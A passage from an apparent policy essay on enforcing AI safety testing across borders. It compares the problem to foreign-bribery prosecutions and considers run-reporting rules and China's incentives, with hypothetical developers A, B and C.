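The strongest reply is that officials do not have to wait for the release. If developers had to report a run when it began, regulators would have months to ask for test results and could warn a cloud company or stop further chip sales if none arrived. This might work well against A and C, but it would not stop B from publishing.

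**Home state's view.** When the United States charged Total, French prosecutors were seeking a trial over the same bribes. China is unlikely to help American officials pursue B, because it wants a strong AI industry and sees US chip controls as an attempt to hold it back. Agreement is also harder to reach over AI than over bribery, because an advanced model may have military value.

But many governments once tolerated foreign bribery too, and they changed their laws partly because a treaty would also bind their competitors. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services, mainly to control their output. It also has its own reasons to fear a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. If it agreed to require tests for that danger, Chinese regulators could inspect B directly, which American officials cannot do.
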